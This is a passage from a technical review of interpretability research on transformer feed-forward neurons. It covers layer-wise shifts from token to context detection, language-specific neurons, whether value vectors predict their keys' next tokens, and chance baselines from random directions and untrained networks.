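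Gurnee and colleagues infer from the weights that the first quarter of the layers has much more superposition than later layers. In their idealised model, a neuron that responds to many word pairs needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that it activates only on a good match. The early layers show this combination. The neurons that appear dedicated to a whole context, like those for French and Go, are mostly in middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues add that it's extremely hard to prove that such a neuron responds to nothing else.

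This seems to conflict with the idea that OPT has more neurons than it needs in its lower layers. Part of the explanation may be that one study counts single tokens and the other counts word pairs. A model can dedicate a neuron to "weather", but it doesn't have enough neurons for every two-word phrase. Model size also matters, because the number of specialised neurons in OPT grows with size, particularly for longer word sequences. The largest OPT model has almost ten times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues used. In both families, though, the lower layers largely respond to words and short phrases.

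### Language-specific rows in XGLM

Researchers can use multilingual models to test the shift without topic labels. If lower layers detect words and upper layers detect meaning, a sentence and its translation should activate different rows in the lower layers and similar rows in the upper layers.

Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023), in *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*, tried this with the 24-layer, 1.7-billion-parameter version of XGLM, a Meta model trained on 30 languages. They fed it Czech sentences and their English translations one subword at a time, and recorded the ten rows with the highest activations for every prefix. The number of different rows in these top tens and the number shared by both languages rise over layers 1 to 4 and fall over layers 19 to 24. The number of rows that appear only for Czech drops in the middle layers, but the number that appear only for English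 does not. The training data contained about 93 times as much English as Czech, which may explain this difference.

The two researchers then tested how accurately a classifier could identify a text's language from the activations of individual rows. Rows that gave high accuracy were more common near the model's input and output than in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that both ends of the model are more language-specific than the middle.

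Bhattacharya and Bojar's next paper, *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs* (2024), reached a different conclusion. They studied four sizes of XGLM and compared English with Czech, French, German and Hindi. They concluded that rows in early layers are multilingual and that rows become language-specific near the output. But one of their measures conflicts with this conclusion. For each prefix in one language, they found the prefix in the other language with the most similar activations, and added up the distances. By this measure, rows become steadily more multilingual with depth, except in the largest model, where the middle layers are the most multilingual.

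The 1.7-billion-parameter model appears in both papers, so a difference between models cannot explain the conflict. These are the results for its first-layer rows:

| Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of individual rows at telling Czech from English (2023) | Language-specific | Less language-specific | Language-specific |
| Distance between the activations of matching prefixes (2024) | Least similar | More similar | Most similar |
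| Correlation between the rankings of neurons in two languages (2024) | Similar | Similar | Less similar |

The rankings and the classifiers measure different things. For the rankings, Bhattacharya and Bojar added up each neuron's activations over all prefixes in a language, ranked the neurons by the total, and compared the rankings across languages. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 5.0 on English and 4.5 on Czech. It would rank near the top in both languages, so a layer full of such neurons would look multilingual by the rankings. But a classifier could use any one of these neurons to tell the languages apart almost every time, so the layer would count as language-specific by that measure.

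In the 2024 paper, different sets of English sentences also produce very similar neuron rankings in the early and middle layers, which makes the early-layer rankings look even less informative. If the same neurons rank highest whatever the text, the English and Czech rankings can correlate highly even if the model doesn't process the two languages in a shared way. It would be more useful to know how much lower the correlation is between two languages than between two sets of English sentences.

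Distances between prefixes could shrink in the last layers simply because fewer neurons there have a non-zero activation and large activations are concentrated in fewer neurons. The published procedure does not correct for this. The classifiers test most directly whether individual rows carry information about the language, so the 2023 result deserves more weight on that question, although it comes from only one pair of languages.

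Newer studies of other models mostly agree with it. Many of them use a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) sets out. For each neuron, one computes the share of tokens in each language on which it is active, rescales these shares so that they sum to one, and calls them *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The entropy is

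LAPE = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

A low value means that the neuron is active mostly on one or a few languages. With two languages and natural logarithms, a neuron active on 30% of the tokens in both languages scores 0.69, while one active on 30% in one language and 1% in the other scores 0.14.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B are concentrated in the early and late layers, both when LAPE identifies them and when the paper's new method does. The concentration is quite uneven, with LAPE selecting 43, 2, 11 and 90 neurons in Llama's first four layers. The two methods also differ on which neurons they select in the first layer, where a comparable set from the new method has 22 neurons and shares only one with LAPE's 43.

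*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a Persian model that fills in missing words rather than predicting the next one. Language-specific neurons were again concentrated near the two ends, in layer 2 and the top layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found the same pattern in features learned by transcoders, separately trained sparse networks that imitate feed-forward layers. The middle layers contained features shared between languages, but features for determiners and prepositions remained largely language-specific.

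This shape makes sense if the layers near the input process tokens from a particular language and the layers near the output produce them. The layers in between can represent at least some of the content in a form that different languages share.

### What happens near the output

If the last layers return to single tokens, English text should show signs of it too. Lad and colleagues deleted individual layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Most of these changes preserved 72% to 95% of the original accuracy, but removing the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other measurements, they propose that the model works in four stages. It joins nearby tokens, builds up features of the context, begins to turn them into predictions about halfway through, and sharpens the prediction in the last layers. They stress that the stages have fuzzy boundaries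 and can overlap.

Part of the evidence comes from neurons whose values raise the probability of particular next tokens. These neurons become common in the second half of the models, though neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber them in the last layers. This is good evidence about what the late layers contribute to the output, but it does not establish what their keys detect.

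Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 models with gated neurons, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They computed the cosine between one of each neuron's two first-layer rows and the neuron's value. In all 12 models, the median cosine is positive in the early and middle layers, so neurons there tend to add more of the direction they detect, but it becomes negative towards the last layers, where neurons tend to remove that direction. The method uses only the weights, so it needs no corpus or annotators, but it also doesn't show what the directions mean.

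*The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B that are active when a particular noun is about to appear. There are few before layers 15 to 17, about 1,500 at layer 17 and about 3,500 from layer 24 on. The paper interprets this as a change from representing the current and previous tokens to deciding on the next one. The count includes features that were active for only one noun, some of which may have been active by accident. The number of features linked to a whole category of nouns increases only a little after layer 15, then stays level until a sudden rise in the last layer.

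In a small but clear example from Arora and colleagues, the information that neurons represent changes from a property of the text so far to a property of the next word. After "The secretaries near the cars", the next word must be "have", not "has", to agree with "secretaries". At "secretaries" and "near", neurons in the middle layers represent the number of the noun. At "cars", just before the verb, the relevant neurons are in very late layers and represent the number of the coming verb.

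*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for texts on different subjects. In layer 5, nearly all subjects activate much the same neurons. In layer 15, and especially layer 25, only similar subjects share neurons. By layer 35, the overlap between all subjects has increased again. This is the best available match for the 2021 claim about topics because it compares texts by subject and measures the neurons themselves. The results suggest that the influence of subject matter on which neurons are active peaks some way below the top layer. They do not show what the neurons in layer 35 respond to, and next-token detection is only one possibility.

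Ye and colleagues saw support for the 2021 trend in another test. They edited neuron activations to try to change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, and found that its other attributes were more likely to stay unchanged when the edit was in a later layer. But in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, for which they print the figures, only about 1% of the edits changed the intended attribute. An edit that has no effect also leaves the other attributes unchanged, so this is weak evidence that later neurons are more semantic.

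The studies fit a single change near the midpoint better than a steady gradient. The OPT models, Gemma-3-4B and the models that Lad and colleagues studied all show some change about halfway up. A steady gradient would not explain why token detectors can become more numerous before they become rarer, or why language-specific neurons are concentrated at both ends. But a single change does not explain the last layers. The most plausible account is that dependence on context rises through the lower half of the model, and that the layers near the output return to single tokens, though to the next token rather than the current one.

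I would be wrong to treat both halves of this account as equally secure.

Evidence for the rise comes from neurons in several model families. Evidence for the return comes mostly from values, learned features and differences between languages, and less from tests of what late keys detect in ordinary text.

The students' labels show no such return, since semantic patterns remain prominent up to layer 16. This may be partly because the students read only the text up to the position where the key was active. A key that detects "a closing time comes next" would produce a list of unfinished time ranges, like the one for key 2989 in layer 13, which the student labeled semantic. But the likely next word usually changes with every word of a sentence. If most upper-layer keys detected it, their activations should be much lower one word earlier, and the deletion test found smaller falls in upper layers.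 The upper layers of that model therefore probably contain many keys that stay active on a topic over several words, as well as keys that detect the likely next word. Applying the 95% criterion of Voita and colleagues to the upper half of a model, with the next token in place of the current one, would help estimate the proportions.

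## How often a row's trigger matches its paired output vector

Geva and colleagues conjectured that a value represents the distribution of tokens that follows its key's pattern. For example, a key that is active on "sentenced to twenty days in" should have a value that favours words like "jail". To test this, they compared each value with the token that follows its key's strongest trigger example. Exact matches were rare, at most 3.5% of the neurons in any layer, but an exact match is a very demanding test. Later studies compared keys and values in other ways and found many more related pairs, including many in which the value points away from what the key detects.

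### From a value to a ranking of tokens

To choose the next token, a language model compares the last vector in the residual stream with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. These token vectors are the columns of the output embedding matrix, E. The dot product of the stream with a token's column is the token's score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Geva and colleagues put single values through essentially the same calculation:

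**p**ᵢ = softmax(**v**ᵢ·E)

For example, take the value (0, 1, 3) and an invented vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Token's vector | Score | Probability | Probability if the activation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "conference" | (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 97.6% | 82.1% |
| "the" | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| "banana" | (0, −1, 0) | −1 | 0.7% | 6.7% |

The activation multiplies the value vector. Any positive activation changes the token probabilities but not their order, so the value vector's ranking of tokens doesn't depend on the input.

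This reading assumes that all layers use the same vector space as the output embedding. Geva and colleagues call the assumption naive, but it has some basis, because a value from layer 3 is still one term in the running sum that reaches the output. However, the layers in between also read that sum and may cancel the value or respond to it. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) measured how much of a neuron's contribution survives in models with 405 million parameters. About three fifths of the expected contribution was left four layers later, and only a fifth after twelve layers. The ranking of a lower-layer value may therefore be a poor indicator of its eventual effect on the output.

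### The 2021 result

For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the token that its value vector ranks first with the token that follows its key's strongest trigger example in the corpus. The agreement rate is the share of neurons for which the two tokens match.

The share of rows whose trigger matches their paired output vector is close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rises quickly from layer 11 to reach 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 rows. Even if all six layers from 11 to 16 reached that top rate, only about 860 of the model's 65,536 rows would match, or 1.3%.

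Geva and colleagues compared this match rate with chance. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time, or about once in every 66 layers of this size. The observed peak is roughly 9,000 times higher, and they concluded that upper-layer values have predictive power.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" is more cautious about the lower layers, where the values may not share the output's vector space. If they don't, the near-zero match rate there reflects the method's limits more than the content of the values.

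### How much agreement to expect by chance

A uniform guess is a weak comparison because some tokens are far more common than others. Within one layer, let *p*(*w*) be the share of strongest trigger examples that come just before the token *w*, and *q*(*w*) the share of values that rank *w* first. If the pairing of keys with values were random, the expected agreement rate would be

Σ *p*(*w*)*q*(*w*)

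with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. This equals the uniform figure if the values' top tokens are spread evenly over the vocabulary. It can be much higher if the values and the corpus favour the same tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comma follows 5% of the trigger examples and that 10% of the values rank the comma first. The comma alone then contributes 0.5%, more than 1,000 times the uniform figure, although no value has anything to do with its own key.

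The match rate expected by chance cannot exceed the share of trigger examples followed by the most frequent next token. If no token followed more than 5% of the examples, chance could account for the full 3.5% only if at least 70% of the values in a layer ranked a very common token first, which seems extreme. But trigger examples are not ordinary text, and one token could follow a larger share of them. If a comma followed a quarter of them, it would be enough for 14% of the values to rank the comma first.

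In the lower layers, trigger examples must often precede common tokens too, yet the agreement rate is near zero, so the values there can't often have common tokens at the top. But the upper layers are closer to the output, and their values may well favour common tokens more.

Randomly re-pairing a layer's 4,096 keys and 4,096 values many times, and computing the agreement rate each time, would show how much agreement to expect by chance. The average over all possible shuffles equals the sum above. Geva and colleagues had already computed the two tokens this test requires for each neuron, but they report only the uniform figure. A shuffled rate of 0.1% would leave the 2021 result almost unchanged, while a rate of 3% would account for most of the observed agreement. A list of the matching tokens would also help, since 143 matches on words like "jail" would be much stronger evidence than 143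 matches on commas.

Oh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on weights instead of tokens. They trained models of three sizes and measured how symmetrically each layer responds to small changes in its input, which depends on which key is paired with which value. They then re-paired the values at random 999 times. Every trained model scored higher than all of its re-pairings, while untrained models fell within the range of theirs. They also shuffled the values partway through training and then continued training. The keys hardly moved, but the values turned towards directions that suited their new keys. These results are strong evidence that training fits values to keys, but they do not show that the values predict the next word, and the 2021 model still lacks a baseline.

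### Ranks and confident values

Geva and colleagues also measured where each value ranks the token that follows its key's strongest trigger example, and found that this rank improves through the layers. As with the agreement rate, this trend could have another explanation. If upper-layer values rank common tokens higher in general, the next token will tend to rank higher whether or not the value belongs to that key. Comparing the real pairs with shuffled ones would separate the two explanations here too.

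Geva and colleagues' analysis of confident values is more persuasive. These values give their top token a much higher probability than others do, and they match their triggers more often. The researchers took the 100 values with the highest top probability in the whole model, 97 of them in layers 11 to 16, and checked each against its 50 strongest trigger examples instead of just one. For 46 of the 100 values, the top token followed at least one of those examples.

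They print six of these cases:

| Layer | Value's top token | Trigger examples it follows, out of 50 | One such example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | "part" | 46 (92%) | "Comet served only briefly with the fleet, owing in large" |
| 16 | "line" | 42 (84%) | "Sailing from Lorient in October 1805 with one ship of the" |
| 15 | "each" | 34 (68%) | "But when bees and wasps resemble" |
| 16 | "played" | 8 (16%) | "Padukone was cast as the supportive girlfriend of a depressed man (" |
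| 13 | "extratropical" | 2 (4%) | "large scale storms such as" |
| 12 | "jail" | 2 (4%) | "Grady was sentenced to twenty days in" |

No word comes close to making up 92% of ordinary text, so the key and value that match on "part" must be related. The two matches for "jail" are also unlikely to be coincidence. If "jail" made up one token in 10,000, an invented but generous figure, the chance of finding it after two or more of 50 random prefixes would be about one in 80,000.

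The count of 46 is harder to interpret because one match in 50 is a low requirement. A token that makes up 1% of the text follows at least one of 50 random prefixes 40% of the time, while one that makes up 0.01% does so only 0.5% of the time. The count therefore depends on how common the 100 top tokens are. The other 54 of the 100 most confident values had no match among 50 trigger examples, far more than we would expect if a confident value were simply a prediction of the next word.

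### Related pairs that don't match

A key and its value can be closely related even if the value's top token rarely matches the next token in the key's trigger examples, because many different tokens could follow the same pattern. If the most likely token follows a pattern 20% of the time, a value that represents the next-token distribution perfectly will match only about one trigger example in five.

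Gerstner and Schütze give some good examples from a newer model, OLMo-7B. They selected neurons in its last layers that were likely to be easy to interpret, and compared their values with their strongest triggers:

| Top token of the value | End of the strongest trigger example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "there" | "here or" | "there" |
| "review" | A line break after the description of an e-book | "Reviews" |
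| "well" | "Could have saved myself some time. Oh" | A comma, then "well" |
| "these" | "social media tools change and come and go at the drop of a hat" | A full stop |

Only "there" would count towards the agreement rate. The value for "review" differs from a match only by a capital letter and a plural, and the one for "well" is one token early. The text about social media could easily have continued with "these days", and Gerstner and Schütze think this is why the neuron is active there.

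A value that promotes a whole subject will also score poorly. In the 2022 study of values described earlier, readers could assign far more of the top tokens to a shared concept for values than for random vectors. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, cite an example from this research in which a key detects references to TV shows and its value promotes words such as "episode" and "season". Many different words can follow a passage about television, so such a neuron would usually fail the exact test. However, the 2022 study looked at values alone, so it makes the conjecture about pairs more plausible but doesn't test it.

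Earlier studies found that neurons often mix several concepts. In such a neuron, the output vector's top-ranked tokens may come from one concept and the row's strongest trigger example from another. To separate the concepts, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed a way to split one neuron's weight vector into several directions, each of which singles out a small set of tokens.

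A layer can also predict a word that isn't the top token of any single value. When Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 prefixes through their model, the top token of a layer's combined output differed from the top token of every individual value at least 68% of the time, in every layer they examined. With hundreds of neurons active at once, a token can have the highest total score without ranking first in any one value.

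Many values may mainly affect later layers rather than the output directly. Oh and colleagues measured how much every neuron in three copies of their 405-million-parameter model changed the next-token scores. About seven in ten neurons mainly affected neurons in later layers. Only one in twelve changed the scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens, and five out of six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but the concentration near the output fits the late rise in the agreement rate.

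### Neurons chosen for their values

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, first searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for neurons whose value closely matches the vector of one token, then looked for the texts that activate them. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 best candidates from each of the last five layers and ran 10,000 texts through the model. A neuron whose value matches "as" is active just before the second "as" in "as early as" and "as high as", and before the "as" in "such as". A neuron whose value matches "only" is active on phrases like "for reference purposes".

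These neurons were selected for their values, and the examples presented are the clearest ones, so they don't provide a rate to compare with 3.5%. They are more useful for what they suggest about keys. A neuron for "number" is active in texts about rankings ("peaked at number one") and identification ("passport number"), and different attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, activate it in the two cases. Someone who read only the prefixes, as the students did in 2021, might record two unrelated patterns and think the neuron polysemantic, when including the next word would show a single pattern. Some of the 3.6 patterns per key in the 2021 study could have been parts of a single pattern in the same way.

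Vilas and colleagues adapted the agreement rate to transformers that classify images. These models use image patches as tokens and rank classes such as "zebra" instead of words. For each patch, they took the five most active keys and checked whether the correct class was among the top five classes of the corresponding values. Their rate is therefore a share of patches rather than neurons, and it compares the values with the correct class instead of the next word in a corpus.

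A match by chance is also much more likely in the image models. Five values with five classes each can cover up to 25 of the 1,000 classes, so a uniform guess would include the correct class up to 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% in the language model. Only the way the agreement rates change across layers can be compared directly. In the image models' feed-forward layers, the rate peaked around the second-to-last block, again late in the network.

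They also found that the rate in these layers was significantly higher for images that the model classified correctly than for those it misclassified. This held for every version they tested except one, which averages over all patches to make its prediction. The 2021 study includes no equivalent comparison. The finding connects the pairs to how well the model performs, but it is a correlation, and an easily recognised image might raise both accuracy and agreement.

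### Values that suppress the trigger

The agreement rate uses only the top of a value's ranking. Voita and colleagues also looked at the bottom of the ranking for the token detectors in OPT, which are neurons that are active almost only on a few particular tokens. Scores at the bottom are negative, which means the value makes those tokens less likely.

One of these neurons, in layer 5 of the largest model, detects "weather". Its value promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are natural next words, and the tokens it suppresses most include several spellings of "weather" itself. A detector for "school" in layer 10 promotes "district" and suppresses "school" and "schools". For over 80% of the token detectors, the value points away from the tokens that activate the key, though these tokens are not always the most suppressed. The detector for "he" and "him", for example, suppresses "his" most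 strongly.

A random vector would point away from a given token about half the time, so 80% across thousands of neurons is well above chance. Voita and colleagues did not shuffle the pairs to test whether OPT's output vectors tend to point away from these tokens in general.

Suppressing the current token makes sense because the residual stream at each position starts as that token's vector and must end up as a prediction of the next token. In a model that uses the same token vectors for input and output, any of the "weather" vector left in the stream at the end would make the model more likely to repeat the word. The OPT detectors suggest that the model actively removes the current token, whereas researchers had previously assumed that later additions to the stream outweigh it.

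This partly supports the 2021 conjecture. "Patterns" and "conditions" follow "weather", and they appear in a very low layer, where the 2021 agreement rate was near zero. But the same value also has a second function, which the conjecture doesn't cover and which could not be detected with any measure based on the top token.

### Reading keys as tokens

The agreement rate compares a value with text. One can also compare it with its key directly, using the weights alone. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, argued that a key has a ranking of tokens just as a value does. Let E′ be a matrix that undoes E, so that EE′ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For an input **x** and a key **k**, written as rows,

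**x**·**k** = **x**EE′**k**ᵀ = (**x**E)·(**k**E′ᵀ)

The first factor on the right, **x**E, contains the input's score for every token in the vocabulary, and the second contains the same scores for the key. The dot product of input and key therefore compares two lists of token scores, and the tokens with high scores in **k**E′ᵀ are those that would raise the key's activation. In practice, Dar and colleagues used **k**E instead, the same calculation as for values, because an exact inverse gave top tokens that represented the vector poorly. The derivation ignores biases and layer normalisation.

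Dar and colleagues expected the two rankings to be related because the key controls how much of the value the layer adds. Working mostly with GPT-2 medium, they report that keys and values in the same pair are similar when read this way.

A row's top tokens are not always informative. Avrahamy and colleagues studied gate rows, one of the two kinds of first-layer row in a gated neuron. They had a language model describe the separate directions they found in these rows, then tested whether texts that fit a description activated the neuron more than other texts did. Between 46% and 71% of the directions passed, depending on the model and layer, about two to three times as many as in a random baseline. But when they took a row's top tokens in batches, without their method for separating concepts, the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance.

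Similarity between a key and its value also differs from the value's agreement with the next token. If a key detects "press" and its value promotes "conference", the value predicts what follows, but the two vectors may not be similar. A value that promotes "press" would be similar to the key, but it would repeat what the key detected. Similarity and next-token agreement coincide only near the output, where the residual stream already contains a prediction of the next word. A key can detect that prediction and its value can strengthen it, as in the OLMo neuron for "review".

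### Cosines between first-layer rows and values

Gerstner and Schütze measured this similarity without using the vocabulary. In 12 gated models, they computed the cosine between each neuron's output vector and both of its first-layer rows, the gate row and the linear row. The neuron applies the non-linearity to the dot product of the input with the gate row, then multiplies the result by the dot product of the input with the linear row. They counted a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a clear relation. This cut-off is strict, since two random vectors with OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

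These are their totals for OLMo-7B:

| Relation of the value to the first-layer rows | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the linear row ("enrichment") | 122,607 | 34.8% |
| Opposite to the linear row ("depletion") | 13,330 | 3.8% |
| Related to the gate row only | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| No clear relation to either row | 192,377 | 54.6% |

Almost half of the neurons have a value that is clearly related to one of their own first-layer rows, but the share varies by model and layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, it is 25% overall and up to 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28, where nearly all of these neurons are enrichment neurons. In Yi-6B, enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, almost none of the next layers, and about 25% of each of layers 11 to 17. Depletion neurons are less common and appear later, peaking in OLMo-1B at 17% of neurons in layer 9 of 16.

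The cosines are rarely close to 1, so an output vector seldom just copies what its row detects. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it adds something related. For example, a neuron might detect Ireland and add Dublin. They present this as an interpretation, and the cosine can't confirm it.

The pattern is different in models without gates. In the largest ones that Oh and colleagues trained, 83% of values point away from their own key, compared with half before training. This counts any negative cosine, and the cosines are often small, so it is a much weaker criterion than a cut-off of 0.5. When they reversed the values that oppose their keys, predictions shifted towards common tokens. They leave open why training produces so many opposing pairs.

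Accounting for activations removes part of the contrast with gated models. For a negative input, the usual gate functions return a small negative number, no lower than about -0.28, rather than exactly zero. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, examined the effect on neurons whose value and linear row point in broadly the same direction. These make up 53% to 91% of the neurons in the middle layers of ten gated models. Such a neuron strengthens the direction it reads when its gate is open, but weakens it slightly when the gate is closed, because the gate's negative output reverses the effect.

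At any token, 62% to 83% of the gates are closed. Each closed gate has a small effect, but together these effects outweigh the large effects of the open gates. On average, a gated layer removes 15% to 46% of a direction that an earlier layer added. The closed gates account for most of this removal. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training two of the models while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function, neighbouring layers stopped cancelling each other's output.

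A neuron's trigger examples can therefore mislead readers about its value as well as its key. An enrichment neuron may strengthen a direction on all of its top 25 prefixes, where the gate activation is high, but weaken the same direction on most other tokens in the corpus.

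## Whether random directions and untrained networks show patterns too

Trigger examples can share a pattern for reasons that have little to do with the key. Any 25 prefixes may have something in common by chance. Texts with similar content also tend to have similar vectors, so the texts that score highest on even an arbitrary direction may be related. And some regularity in a network's activations comes from language itself and appears without training. Ruling out these explanations requires comparisons with random texts, random directions and untrained networks. Geva and colleagues report none of these for keys. In other models, random directions and untrained networks did surprisingly well, so a success rate of 160 out of 160 is much weaker evidence than it seems.

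### Patterns in random texts

If a property occurs in a share *p* of the corpus, the chance that it meets the students' three-prefix rule in a list of *n* random prefixes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½*n*(*n* − 1)*p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²

The three subtracted terms are the chances that none, one or two of the prefixes have the property. With *n* = 25 and *p* = 5%, they are 27.7%, 36.5% and 23.1%, which leaves the 13% given earlier.

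But a reader can notice many different properties. If twenty independent properties each occur in 5% of prefixes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.873²⁰, or 93%. With 28 such properties, a random list would contain 3.6 patterns on average, the same number that the students reported per key.

Chance is still very unlikely to explain a rare shared last word. Even in a corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 equally common words, the probability that some word would end three of 25 random prefixes is about one in 43,000.

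### Random directions in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, described earlier, also examined random directions. For each of 624,712 sentences, the researchers took the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of the sentence. This vector often serves as a summary of the whole sentence. It has 768 coordinates, which the paper calls neurons. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels.

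Pairs of annotators read ten sentences from a corpus, which were either the highest-ranked on a coordinate, the highest-ranked along a random direction, or chosen at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random. A pattern again needed at least three examples to count.

| Type of list | Lists | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | Readers disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
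|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Readers found patterns as often for random directions as for the model's own coordinates, and the patterns covered as many sentences. The sample is small, however, and is consistent with a true difference of about 20 percentage points either way. The paper describes the first two rows as 25 neurons and 33 directions, but these are probably numbers of lists, because the counts for the separate corpora add up to the same totals. Several lists may belong to the same neuron.

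The patterns also depended on the corpus. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A description of the neuron based on only one of these corpora could have seemed convincing but failed on the others. On average, the researchers counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The keys in the 2021 study have been tested only on Wikipedia text.

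*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* offers three explanations. One is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy, so the sentences farthest along a direction in one corpus may be far from those farthest along it in another.

Another possible explanation is that similar sentences lie close together within a corpus. If a question about a song lies far along some direction, other questions about songs probably do too, even if the direction has no connection with songs in general. The researchers tested this by measuring how closely the distances among top-ranked sentences resembled the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The resemblance was greater for directions with a pattern (0.026 on average, against 0.010 for those without). This supports the explanation but does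 not show how much of the coherence comes from such clusters.

The remaining explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. Annotators differed in how many patterns they found per list, from an average of 0.56 to 1.6.

The effect persisted when the researchers left out the 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest. These unusual sentences had accounted for 48% of all places in the top tens, so they might have been another explanation for the effect.

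Some of the patterns in the coordinates were real. For 23% to 30% of the pairs of a coordinate and a common word, depending on the corpus, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Fewer than 2% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends did not carry over from one kind of text to another.

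### What the BERT result implies for keys

The random sentences in the BERT study allow a rough estimate of how often a student would report a pattern in 25 random prefixes. Only one student read each list in 2021, so the relevant figure is the BERT study's single-reader rate of 33% rather than the 14% of lists in which both readers found something. Thirty-four independent properties that each occur in 5% of texts would produce the 33% rate for lists of ten. The same properties would produce at least one pattern in 99% of lists of 25, and students would then find a pattern in all 160 lists by luck about one time in five. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed frequency. If each property occurred in 10% of texts, the chance would be 2% or less, but finding a pattern in every list still does not by itself rule out luck.

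Coverage is better evidence. With the 34 properties, the patterns that pass would cover about 44% of the prefixes in a random list, while the students' patterns covered 65% to 80%. The trigger examples therefore probably have more in common than random texts do. This comparison doesn't show whether they have more in common than the top texts for a random direction.

The BERT study does not settle this because its units were coordinates of a sentence vector, not first-layer rows. Both studies ranked texts by a dot product with some direction, and similar texts should cluster in the inputs to a feed-forward layer as well. But there is no obvious reason for single coordinates of BERT's final vector to line up with patterns, so it is not surprising that they did no better than random directions. The near-tie between 80% and 82% therefore does not carry over to keys. The 82% for random directions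 is more relevant, because it means an untrained direction can produce a convincing list most of the time. That figure comes from the last layer of a different kind of model, although the researchers looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the same effect occurs there.

A random direction might even produce lists with a shared last word. In the lowest layers, the vector at each position still depends largely on the current token, so prefixes that end in the same word have similar vectors. One word's vectors will lie farthest along any given direction, and prefixes ending in that word could fill the top of the list. Random directions may therefore reproduce the lists from the lower layers most easily, even though those lists are the hardest to explain by luck in the choice of texts.

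### Scores for untrained networks

Ye and colleagues included an untrained baseline for feed-forward neurons themselves. A language model described each neuron from texts that activate it, then used the description to predict which of 14 other texts would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions:

| Model and layer | Trained | Random weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.710 | 0.679 | 0.031 |
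| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 0.751 | 0.656 | 0.095 |

The trained layers scored higher in both models, but the differences are small compared with the spreads of about ±0.25 that Ye and colleagues report. A second measure gave a similar result. Classifiers that used only a few neurons to recognise properties of a text, such as its sentiment, scored 0.827 with Gemma's trained layer and 0.798 with its random one. For Llama, the scores were 0.876 and 0.837.

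It would be a mistake to conclude from 0.679 that most random neurons have good descriptions. The score comes from a set of tests called *SAEBench* (2025), in which four of the 14 texts are meant to activate the unit and ten are random. For a unit that is rarely active, a judge who always answered "none" would score 10 out of 14, or 0.714, more than either Gemma layer. (Ye and colleagues mention only two activating texts, which would raise this to 0.857.)

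However, feed-forward neurons are often active, and the threshold for counting a text as active is low. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a text counts if the unit exceeds 1% of its maximum activation anywhere in it. Many of the ten random texts may therefore count as active, in which case answering "none" would score much lower. Without the share of active texts for each neuron, it is hard to tell whether the trained and random layers score alike because both are describable or because the descriptions do little to help predict activations in either.

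### Why an untrained network can score well

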